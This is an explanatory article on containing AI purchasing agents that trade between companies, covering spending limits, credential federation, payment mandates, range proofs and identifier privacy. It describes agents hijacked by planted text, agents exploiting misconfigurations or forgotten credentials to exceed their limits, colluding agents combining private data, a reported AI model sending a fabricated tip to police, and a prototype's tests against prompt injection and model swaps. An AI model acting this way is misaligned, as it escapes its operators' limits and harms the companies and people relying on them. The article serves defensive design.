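*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on 1 May 2026, says that until security practices, tests and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They should plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This includes issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, requiring a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request, and isolating agents so that one failure doesn't spread.

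The agencies also want cryptographic identities because, if each agent signs with its own key, its operator can't easily deny later that the agent took an action. Credentials therefore help settle who is responsible, even when they fail to prevent the damage.

NIST followed on 27 October 2026 with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). As summarised by Biometric Update, they require that:

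- each agent has its own identity, which leads back to whoever launched it;
- its access is minimal, temporary and revocable;
- people become involved when the stakes rise;
- what the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try;
- the agent can't alter the record of its actions.

Separating permissions from decisions helps most directly with containment, because it stops planted text from persuading the model to widen its own permissions. NIST had already warned in an August post that protections inside the model were not yet fully equipped for the security problems of agents, and according to the tenets, "guardrails alone are insufficient." NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans to publish a guide with working examples.

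The third document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

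These organisations should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". For A and B, a €10,000 limit in the ordering system is of little use if the agent can find a forgotten test version without one. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend giving agents only the access they need, routing their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and being able to stop them quickly. After an incident, responders should revoke any credentials the agent reached and confirm that the permission restrictions work before restarting it, according to the National Law Review.

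The definition of an incident covers only significant actions that break the operator's limits and that nobody instructed the agent to take. Following planted text counts as following an instruction, so a hijacked purchasing agent would fall outside the definition. An agent that placed the same orders on its own initiative, against A's rules, could fall within it. B's ordering system doesn't need to distinguish between these cases, since it rejects the eleventh order whatever the reason for it.

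In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices tell organisations to monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but leave out OAuth permissions and API tokens. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Drift theft supports his objection. Larsen and colleagues told customers to look for signs of the thieves in Salesforce's logs of what the Drift connection had done, and those logs were outside Salesloft's network.

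All three documents favour containment, but they are expert advice and contain no measurements of how much damage it prevents.

### When the customer is a stranger

A's spending limit mainly protects A from its own agent. B mainly worries that a customer will take €10,000 of bearings and never pay, and B can't tell from A's limit whether A is solvent or even exists.

Most proposals to certify behaviour or grade trust are meant to help with this kind of decision. Under certification, an outside body inspects an agent or its operator and signs the result. Chan and colleagues included certification in their agenda, despite their doubts about certifying future behaviour. Sharif reduces the judgement to a trust level from 0 to 4. A trust list names the issuers or agents that some authority has accepted, so that B doesn't have to investigate each one. Browsers already use such lists to decide which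 certificate authorities to accept for websites.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations refuse any agent or key missing from their trusted registry, and lower an agent's trust score when it behaves oddly.

Containment depends partly on verification. Suppose B lets each new customer order up to €500 on credit. A fraudster who invents 100 companies can take €50,000 of goods without exceeding any customer's limit. B's limit is effective only if somebody has checked that the companies are real and separate, which an issuer can do. An auditor can also check whether an operator keeps its keys in hardware, logs its agents' actions and carries insurance.

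Certification is less useful for predicting what an agent will do. One difficulty is that an agent's capabilities can change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same, which the Kantara Initiative calls identity drift, according to Biometric Update. If an agent was added to a trust list in March and switched models in September, much of the evidence for including it would be out of date.

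A good reputation is also worth stealing or faking. A patient fraudster can place 200 small orders, pay for them all and then disappear without paying for a large one. And if high scores bring wider permissions, attackers gain most by planting text that manipulates the agents with the highest scores.

B would be safer using this evidence to decide how large a limit to set. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar approach inside an organisation, expanding an agent's access and independence in stages and reducing them after failures. B might start a new customer's agent at €500 an hour, paid in advance, and allow €10,000 on credit after six months of paid invoices. Even if B has misjudged the customer, it knows the most it can lose in an hour.

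### Harm that stays within the limits

A spending limit doesn't cap the harm an agent can cause. Suppose A's agent orders the wrong bearings for €1,800 and a machine stands idle for a day while A waits for the right ones. The lost production might cost €50,000, even though the order satisfied every condition. A could reduce this risk by letting the agent buy only parts that fit A's current machines, but somebody would have to maintain a list of those parts.

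Some harmful actions cost no money. The Mitiga co-founder writes that Anthropic said one of its AI models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that nobody noticed for 72 days. A limit of ten messages an hour wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, because one message is enough, but a list of permitted recipients that left out the police could.

Leaked data is harder to contain than money, because A can't cancel what someone has already read. The limits therefore have to apply before the agent reads the data or before anything leaves A's network. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to a strict list of network addresses where possible. That would stop A's agent from sending a competitor's price list to a stranger's website, but the agent still has to be able to reach B's address. If it followed planted instructions to copy the price list into the comments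 field of a valid €50 order, B would receive the price list. The surest safeguard is not to give the agent access to the price list if it doesn't need it.

The limit also fails if A's agent finds another credential with wider permissions, such as an old API key for B's ordering system. According to Biometric Update, Kantara warns of dormant credentials that attackers can exploit and of identities that remain after an agent is retired.

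Shutting down the agent's machine may not stop it either, because the agent may have access to several services at once. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST's report on the workshop lists revoking credentials and containing agents through their permissions among the areas that need more work. A would need to know every key its agent could reach, and search for forgotten ones before the agent did.

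Many limits are too wide. Kovalsky describes how an agent's access grows. The agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, a developer adds a tool to solve an urgent problem, or someone grants broad access because that is quicker to set up. No single change looks alarming, and nobody reviews the total.

According to Kovalsky, only 24% of 275 US federal IT and security leaders surveyed in May 2026 reported high or complete visibility into the connections through which AI systems act. His employer paid for the survey and sells products for this problem, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, an organisation will struggle to remove connections its agents don't need if it can't see which ones they use.

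A could base its limit on the agent's past spending. Suppose the agent spent €3,000 or less in 95 of its last 100 working hours. An hourly limit of €3,000, with a person approving anything above it, would cut the ceiling for unapproved spending by 70%. If the pattern continued, A's staff would have to review extra spending in about five of every 100 hours. That seems worthwhile for bearings, but would be less so for a business with urgent orders at night, when nobody is available to approve them.

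### Who A and B have to trust instead

The limits make A and B depend less on the agent's good behaviour and more on whoever issues the credential, writes the policy and checks the orders.

| Role | What could go wrong | A second safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A thief copies its key and signs credentials with any limit | B's own cap on A's account |
| Author of the policy | Someone types €100,000 in place of €10,000 | A second person's approval |
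| Checker | B's software fails to add an order to the running total | A gateway at A that keeps its own total |

The checker and the people who write policies are easier to trust than the model. The checker compares a few fixed fields and doesn't have to interpret a product description. B's developers can test whether it accepts an order for €2,000.00 and refuses one for €2,000.01, and it should give the same answer every time. The people who write policies can make mistakes or be tricked, but they rarely change the limits, so it is practical for A to have two of them approve each increase.

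B is also poorly placed to check A's limits, because it earns money from every order it accepts. It has a strong reason to refuse orders that A might not pay for, but a weaker reason to look for a bug that lets A's agent spend too much. The signed permission can help because it is evidence of what A authorised. If the contract states that A owes nothing for orders above the limit, B bears the cost of such a bug.

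A fault in any of these roles can also do more damage than a fault in one agent. If A runs 100 purchasing agents with a €10,000 limit each, one hijacked agent can spend €10,000 in an hour, while a broken check on new addresses could let attackers redirect up to €1 million of goods. If a thief has the issuer's key, even that limit no longer applies, as happened at the agency that lost 60,000 emails to forged tokens.

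A should therefore not let an administrator who can issue credentials also change the spending records. B can add a limit that doesn't depend on A's credentials, such as refusing orders from A's account beyond €50,000 a day until someone at B has phoned A.

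## Using agent credentials between organisations

B can apply A's limits only if B accepts the issuer of A's credentials and has software that can interpret their terms. Two companies have to arrange both when they start trading. If B recognises the issuer but has no definition of `purchase`, it knows that A has authorised something but not what. B may also be able to read a €2,000 limit from an issuer it doesn't recognise, but anyone could have written that limit.

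NIST's demonstration project won't help with this at first, because its first phase leaves out untrusted external agents.

### Five ways to recognise A's issuer

A can send B the issuer's public key directly. B then has to check that the key came from A, for example by phoning a number in the signed contract and comparing the key's hash. This is manageable for one customer, but if 1,000 companies all traded with each other, they would need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 such exchanges. More organised methods reduce or automate this work, and they differ in how much a thief can forge with a stolen issuer key.

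| Method | Who must agree beforehand | What a compromised issuer can forge |
|---|---|---|
| Shared root | All members, on one root and its rules | With A's key, A's agents if the root restricts A's issuer to A's names. With the root's key, any member's agents |
| Cross-certification | A and B | A's agents, if B restricts A's issuer to A's names |
| SPIFFE federation | A and B | Any identity in A's trust domain |
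| Identity assertion grant | A, B and whoever runs the agent's software | Grants for any of A's users, at every service that accepts A's identity provider |
| Verifiable credentials with a trust list | B and the list's operator, which must also accept the issuer | Any credential the list allows that issuer to sign, possibly about many companies |

### A shared root

With a shared root, both companies accept an authority that signs a certificate for A's issuer. B needs only the root's public key to check orders from any member, even one it has never dealt with. The members first have to agree on who runs the root and how it checks new members. Anyone who stole the root's private key could create a false issuer in any member's name.

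The root can limit the damage if a member's key is stolen by putting a name constraint in that member's certificate. This standard X.509 extension lists the names that certificates further down the chain may contain, such as those ending in `company-a.example`. If A's issuer then signs a certificate for an agent of Company C, B's software must reject it. Without name constraints, a thief could steal the least careful member's key and impersonate all the others.

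Companies have also identified their software to other companies' servers using certificates from the roots that browsers accept for websites. This worked because the purpose field allowed both server authentication, which a website needs, and client authentication, which A's agent would need when it connects to B.

That option is disappearing. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), certificates issued from 15 March 2027 under the roots that Chrome accepts may list only server authentication as a purpose. The same restriction has applied to new intermediate authorities under those roots since 15 June 2026. If Chrome finds a violation, it stops trusting new certificates from that hierarchy 90 days later.

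Some authorities are moving sooner. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025, updated March 2026), the last users of its client certificates could continue until 8 July 2026. DigiCert plans to stop issuing them on 1 March 2027, although those already issued will remain trusted until they expire. A may therefore still find a public certificate that its agent can use to log in to B, but A would soon need to replace it.

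Chrome's rules don't apply to private certificate authorities, which Let's Encrypt considers better suited to many uses of client authentication. B can keep its public certificate for its website, and only A's agent needs a certificate from a different authority.

### Cross-certification limited to A's names

In cross-certification, B's certificate authority signs a certificate for the public key of A's issuer. B's servers already trust B's authority, so they can verify the chain down to A's agent without a new trust anchor. A name constraint in the cross-certificate restricts A's issuer to certifying A's names. A limit on the chain's length can stop A's issuer from authorising further issuers, which B would otherwise accept without having dealt with them.

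Anyone who steals the issuer's key can still issue credentials for any number of fake agents under A's name. When B learns of the theft, it can revoke the cross-certificate, which shuts out all of A's agents at once.

The constraint covers only the certificate's standard name fields. Sharif's `ownerOrganization` field is in a separate extension, so a compromised issuer at A could write "Company C" there and still satisfy the constraint. B should therefore use the constrained name to determine which company to bill, and reject the certificate if `ownerOrganization` names a different company.

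### Exchanging trust anchors with SPIFFE federation

Under SPIFFE federation, A and B exchange trust bundles. B uses the keys in A's bundle only to verify credentials for names in A's trust domain. An attacker who compromises a SPIRE server at A can therefore forge credentials for A's purchasing agent or payroll software, but not for an agent of Company C. If A put its purchasing agents in a separate trust domain and gave B only that domain's keys, a compromise elsewhere at A wouldn't affect B.

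A publishes its current bundle at a web address and B downloads it regularly, so A can replace its keys without asking B to sign anything. B must verify that the download comes from A. It can rely on the web certificate for that address, but an attacker who obtained a false certificate and redirected B's traffic could replace A's keys with others. Alternatively, B can check the download against A's existing SPIFFE keys, if it received the first bundle securely.

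Federation covers only identity. B still needs a rule that allows `spiffe://company-a/purchasing-agent` to place orders, and a signed permission from A that states how large those orders may be.

### Exchanging A's token for one of B's

Many companies already let their employees log in to other companies' services through a single identity provider, an arrangement called single sign-on. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose using the same relationship for access between applications. For an agent working for a buyer at A, the exchange would go like this:

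1. The buyer logs in through A's identity provider, and the agent's software receives a signed statement of who the buyer is.
2. The software returns this statement to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to B's authorisation server.
3. If A's policy allows it, the identity provider signs the grant. The buyer doesn't have to approve anything at B.
4. The software presents the grant to B's authorisation server, which checks the signature, the address, the expiry time and whether the grant names this software.
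5. B's authorisation server applies B's own policy and issues an access token, which the agent sends with its order.

B's ordering system deals only with tokens from B's own authorisation server and doesn't need to recognise A's identity provider. But the software must already have relationships with both A's identity provider and B's authorisation server. B must also already accept that identity provider for single sign-on and know which of its own accounts belongs to each of A's users.

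A thief who controlled the identity provider could sign grants for any of A's users, at every service that trusts that provider. Stealing only the grant for B would not give access to another supplier, because the grant names B's authorisation server. The draft makes proof of possession optional. If the software hasn't used it to tie the grant to a key, the grant may work for anyone who can also pass as that software.

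The grant always identifies a user, which suits an agent working for one buyer better than one that runs overnight for a whole department. An optional field can identify whoever is acting for the user, such as an agent, but the draft has no rules for checking the agent's token or deciding what goes in this field. Parecki and colleagues warn that software could combine a valid statement about a user with an unrelated agent's token, and so obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. B may therefore know which buyer and which application sent an order, but not which agent.

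In the draft's examples, a grant lasts 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, but the access token obtained with it lasts a day. These are only sample values, but if B used them and A withdrew the buyer's access at noon, the agent might still be able to place orders the next morning unless A also told B.

The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, but it isn't yet a standard. The May 2026 version expires on 22 November 2026.

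### Accepting a stranger through a trust list

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can present to many services. For example, Company B might accept a credential from a company register stating that a certain public key belongs to Company A. A could then sign its agent's permissions with the matching private key. B checks the credential using the register's own public key, which it finds on a trust list. A and B don't need to have met, but B has to trust the list's operator, and the operator has to have checked the register.

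However, a thief with the register's key could forge a credential for any company, and a thief who controlled the list could add a false issuer. The list should state what each issuer may vouch for. Otherwise, B might trust a university listed for issuing degrees to say who may spend A's money.

For a regular customer such as A, it seems best for B to accept A's own keys, but only for names that belong to A. SPIFFE federation does this with little work if both companies already use SPIFFE. A trust list is more useful when a stranger places a first order, and B should keep that order small anyway.

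National standards may add another obstacle. China has its own standard for interconnecting agents. If a Chinese supplier expects credentials in a form that A's issuer doesn't produce, A will need a second credential or a gateway that translates the first. Both companies would have to trust a gateway, since a fault in it could change a €2,000 limit.

### A prototype with no shared root

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a November 2026 preprint by Nguyen and Husain, describes a prototype in which each organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners. The preprint also includes attacks on the certificates themselves.

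An agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, and its certificate links that identifier to an organisation and a role. ATI accepts a certificate only if:

- it comes from an authority in the federation and the signature is valid;
- the identifier matches the key that signed the request;
- the authority belongs to the organisation named in the certificate;
- the certificate has not expired and nobody has revoked the agent.

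ATI also compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, applies a few rules to each tool call, and records permitted actions in a signed log. All of this runs outside the model.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with university offices, such as a registrar and a financial aid office, and used two of them in the security tests. They prepared 14 attacks with five wordings each and ran every wording three times on each of five models, for 75 planned trials per attack. Five AI models then voted on whether the system had stopped each attempt.

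The table shows how often it stopped each attack before and after the relevant check was added. For the last four attacks, which the blocking checks barely address or don't target, the table compares results with no defences and with all defences.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider has no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| A certificate comes from outside the federation | 56% | 100% |
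| A certificate has expired | 54% | 100% |
| An authority vouches for another organisation | 75% | 100% |
| An attacker has compromised a partner organisation | 37% | 93% |
| Someone has swapped the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone has replaced a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone has changed the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A request repeats a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 16% | 71% |
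| A document contains a prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| Authorised agents combine private data | 31% | 32% |
| An agent has orders to steal another office's data | 44% | 67% |
| An insider requests a bulk export | 96% | 81% |

Without defences, an attack failed only when the model refused, and refusal rates varied widely between models. Two of the five models never stopped the prompt injection, while another stopped it in 93% of trials. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points in the untargeted attacks as noise, so the changes in the last two rows aren't evidence that ATI helped against one attack or made models more vulnerable to the other.

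Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For the 11 attacks they tested in every configuration, it rose from 40% to 80%. For the other three (the expired certificate, the authority vouching for another organisation and the changed system prompt), they tested only the configurations with no defences and with the deciding check, and inferred the other figures from the design. These averages depend on the mix of attacks, and would be lower with more prompt injection and fewer expired certificates.

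The data also had problems. Some runs with no defences or with only the identity check recorded empty replies from three of the models, which may have distorted the "before" figures. Four of the five judges were also models under test. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

### What the certificate tests establish

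In one attack, a compromised authority vouched for an organisation it didn't own. ATI rejected the certificate every time, because the authority's name has to match the organisation's. B needs the same check in case a thief steals the key of A's issuer. With it, the thief can't impersonate Company C, but can still create convincing agents for A.

ATI's check of the model and tools wouldn't expose those agents either. In the software Nguyen and Husain released, the caller's own authority signs the record of the approved model, tools and prompt, so a thief with that authority's key could approve any model. B would need another limit, such as a cap on A's whole account.

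ATI rejected an expired certificate in testing, but the test did not change the certificate's expiry date. The prototype stores that date beside the signed data instead of inside it, so an attacker can change it without invalidating the signature. An attacker who had stolen the agent's private key could move the date forward each time the certificate expired, and could keep using the key until somebody noticed the theft and revoked the certificate. Nguyen and Husain recommend a simple fix, which is to sign the date along with the other data.

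Collusion has no such remedy. In the test, one request gathered a student's financial information from one office and their grades from another. Both agents were allowed to share this information, and an honest task that needed both records would look the same. ATI therefore allows such requests and marks them for review. B could face the same problem if one of its agents told A's agent what a competitor had ordered and another told it what the competitor had paid.

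The simulation also left out much of the boundary between organisations. All eight organisations ran in one process, and ATI checked a request's certificate only where the request entered the federation. When the request passed to the second organisation, the only entry check was whether that organisation had revoked its partner. The results therefore show that the checks produce the right decisions, but not that two companies with separate systems can operate them together.

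The tests also didn't cover the feature that Nguyen and Husain consider most distinctive, which lets the receiving organisation check what the caller is running. The package does this with a signed report from the caller's host, but the tests used direct comparisons inside the same process instead. A host under an attacker's control could send a false report, and the package can't detect this by itself.

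ATI would also block A's orders to B. Its rules let organisations read each other's data but never write it, and an order from A creates a record in B's database. Nguyen and Husain leave signed delegation tokens to a real deployment, so ATI mostly identifies who is asking, and B still needs a way to decide what A's agent may do.

### B grants no more than the overlap

The permission B gives the agent should be no wider than both A's grant and B's own policy:

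P_given ⊆ P_A ∩ P_B

Here P_A is what A allows its agent to do, P_B is what B allows A to do, and ⊆ means that B may give all of the overlap or less. The overlap might look like this:

| Term | A's grant | B's policy | The most B should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | €2,000 | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| Total for the hour | €10,000 | €8,000 of credit | €8,000 |
| Goods | The whole catalogue | No export-controlled parts | The catalogue without those parts |
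| New address | A human's approval | EU addresses only | An approved address in the EU |

If B applied its own €5,000 limit to each order because A is a good customer, A's containment would fail. If B applied A's €10,000 total, it would extend €2,000 more credit than it meant to.

The identity assertion grant leaves the final decision with B. Its authorisation server can narrow A's request or refuse it, and the grant can carry detailed terms in the Rich Authorization Requests format. B should tell the agent exactly what it has granted. An agent that doesn't know B has reduced its requested €10,000 spending limit might order €8,000 of machine parts and then be unable to buy the last €2,000 of parts needed to use them.

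If A adds a term that B's software doesn't recognise, such as "low-carbon delivery only", B should refuse the grant and name the term so that A can explain or remove it.

### Agreeing on what "pay" means

Trujillo's draft includes signed grants that let one organisation's agents create an agent from a template that another organisation owns. A grant can limit the new agent's permissions, its lifetime and the number of times anyone may create it. But the draft defines only one operation, `spawn`, which creates another agent. The meaning of any other operation name, including those in the draft's own examples, depends on the deployment.

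The draft requires software to compare names byte by byte, so `Pay` and `pay` are different names. This prevents disagreements about which name someone signed, but two organisations could still both sign `pay` and mean different things by it.

Even a simple limit of €2,000 needs a definition. An order of €1,800 is within A's limit before tax, but B's 21% tax brings the total to €2,178. A and B have to agree on whether the limit includes tax and delivery, whether a cancelled order restores the budget, and whether an order placed at 10:59 is valid if B doesn't accept it until 11:01.

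If 100 customers each had to learn the definitions used by 50 suppliers, that could mean 100 × 50 = 5,000 separate pieces of work. With a shared industry vocabulary, each company would connect its own systems to the vocabulary once, for a total of about 150. Competing suppliers would find it hard to agree on the definitions, and an agreed vocabulary will probably leave out some terms that matter to particular companies.

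### Payment mandates as a worked case

Payments are one area where companies are trying to agree on such definitions. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the donation was announced on 28 April 2026 and that Mastercard contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent.

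*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate in AP2 version 0.2, which Google released with the donation. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt. Version 0.2 also added payments made with no human present. Google's example is an agent that buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale.

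Both kinds of mandate have two stages. Before the purchase, an open mandate records the user's instructions. Once the checkout is final, the mandate becomes closed. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a closed mandate records authorisation for a specific amount tied to that checkout.

UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies how to use the mandates in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a protocol for shopping through software such as agents. If A and B used it for 40 bearings, the purchase might go like this:

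1. A buyer at A authorises the agent in advance to buy bearings for up to €2,000.
2. The agent chooses 40 bearings at €45 each. B returns the checkout terms, including the €1,800 price, and signs them.
3. A's side signs a closed Checkout Mandate that contains B's complete terms and B's signature.
4. A's side also signs a Payment Mandate for the €1,800.
5. B checks the Checkout Mandate, and the payment side checks the Payment Mandate.
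6. Receipts record the purchase and the payment.

A's signature covers B's signature, so if either company later changes the terms, the other can prove it. A can show the €1,800 price that B signed if B sends an invoice for €1,900, and B can show the mandate for 40 bearings if A claims that it ordered only 20. AP2 explicitly provides for using mandates as evidence in disputes.

A closed mandate records one basket at one price, so B doesn't have to work out what A meant by `pay`. The August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates* also lets each side declare which mandate format it supports, so they can find out whether they're compatible before the agent fills a basket.

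Even with the mandates, planted text can steer the agent's choice of bearings. Each closed mandate covers one checkout, so someone still has to keep A's running totals. According to AP2's documentation, the initial version supports payments such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later. That suits an online shop better than a supplier that sends monthly invoices.

### Proving that a limit covers an order

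The UCP mandates use the SD-JWT format, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal some fields and hide others. For each field that may need to stay hidden, the issuer combines the field's name and value with a long random number, hashes the result and signs only the hash. To reveal a field, the agent sends B the field's name, value and random number, and B checks that they produce the signed hash.

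The random number prevents guessing. Without it, B could hash "€1,000", "€2,000" and other likely limits until one matched.

This method either reveals a value or hides it. For an order of €1,800, B needs to know that A's limit is high enough, but not the exact amount. A's issuer can make this possible by signing a series of yes-or-no statements. If the limit is €5,000, the issuer signs separate fields for "may order up to €500", "up to €1,000", "up to €2,000" and "up to €5,000". The agent reveals only the €2,000 statement, so B can accept the order and learns only that the limit is at least €2,000.

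A range proof reveals even less. Suppose the limit is L = 2,000. A's issuer picks a random number r and signs the value

C = g^L · h^r

where g and h are public values in a system of arithmetic that makes it infeasible to find the exponents. B can't work out L from C, and A can't later claim that C stands for a different limit. To check an order of €1,800, B computes

D = C / g^1800 = g^(L − 1800) · h^r

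The agent's software now has to prove that L − 1800 isn't negative. Here the difference is 200, or 11001000 in binary. The software hides each binary digit in the same way as the limit, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up D. With 14 digits, the difference has to lie between 0 and 16,383. If the limit were €1,500, the difference would be −300. Exponents in this arithmetic wrap around, so −300 would become a number far too large for 14 digits, and the proof would fail.

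B can check the hourly budget in the same way. If B has recorded €5,400 of spending by A's agent, it can ask for proof that the budget covers €5,400 + €1,800 = €7,200. B keeps the running count without learning that the budget is €10,000.

B could still discover the limit by quoting several prices. If the limit is a multiple of €100 up to €10,000, B could find it with seven quotes, halving the remaining range each time. A's software should therefore produce a proof only for an order the agent intends to place, and cap the number of proofs it makes.

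Some cryptocurrencies already use range proofs, but these proofs are harder to build and check than a list of signed statements. The signed statements should be private enough for most orders of bearings.

### Identifiers that reveal who trades with whom

Organisations can still recognise an agent in ATI when its limit is hidden, because an agent that keeps the same key has the same identifier everywhere. If A's agent asks both B and a rival supplier for prices, the two suppliers can compare logs and see that the same agent contacted them both. They could then work out when A is shopping around and how often it chooses each of them. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI's certificates and logs can reveal relationships between organisations, and that ATI lacks comprehensive privacy controls.

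An identifier can itself reveal information. Trujillo points out that one common type, a version 7 UUID, contains its creation time to the millisecond. Agent identifiers appear in error messages and audit records, where people who never see the certificate may read them. He recommends the random version 4 for agents whose creation time should stay private.

Parecki and colleagues say that an authorisation server's public settings must not list the identity providers it accepts, because the list could reveal who B's customers are. They also advise identity providers to leave out of the grant any user identifiers that B doesn't need, such as email addresses, because the software carrying the grant can read them.

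Company A can make it harder for suppliers to compare their records of its agent by giving the agent a different key and identifier for each supplier. A keeps a private record of which identifiers belong to the same agent, so it can still investigate a dispute. The suppliers can't link the identifiers directly, but the name "Company A", a shared network address or identical orders may reveal that they belong to the same agent.

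Selective disclosure doesn't prevent this kind of linking. If the agent shows the same SD-JWT to two suppliers, both receive the same issuer signature and hashes, even if the agent reveals different fields to each. To prevent linking, the agent needs a separate credential for each supplier, with new random numbers and a new key.

Using a new identifier for every order would hide more, but B couldn't tell that ten orders came from one agent, so it couldn't apply the cap of ten or the €10,000 total without another way to link them. One identifier per supplier is a reasonable compromise for A and B, because B can keep its running total and other suppliers can't easily match their records with B's.

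This privacy also makes it harder for suppliers to warn each other. If A's agent starts placing fraudulent orders, B can block the agent's identifier, but the next supplier sees a different one. B would have to report the fraud to A, or to an intermediary that can link the identifiers, and rely on that party to act.

People's private errands, such as the trip in Flanagan's example, are more sensitive than a company's purchasing habits. An agent working for a private person therefore has more reason to use a separate identifier at each service.
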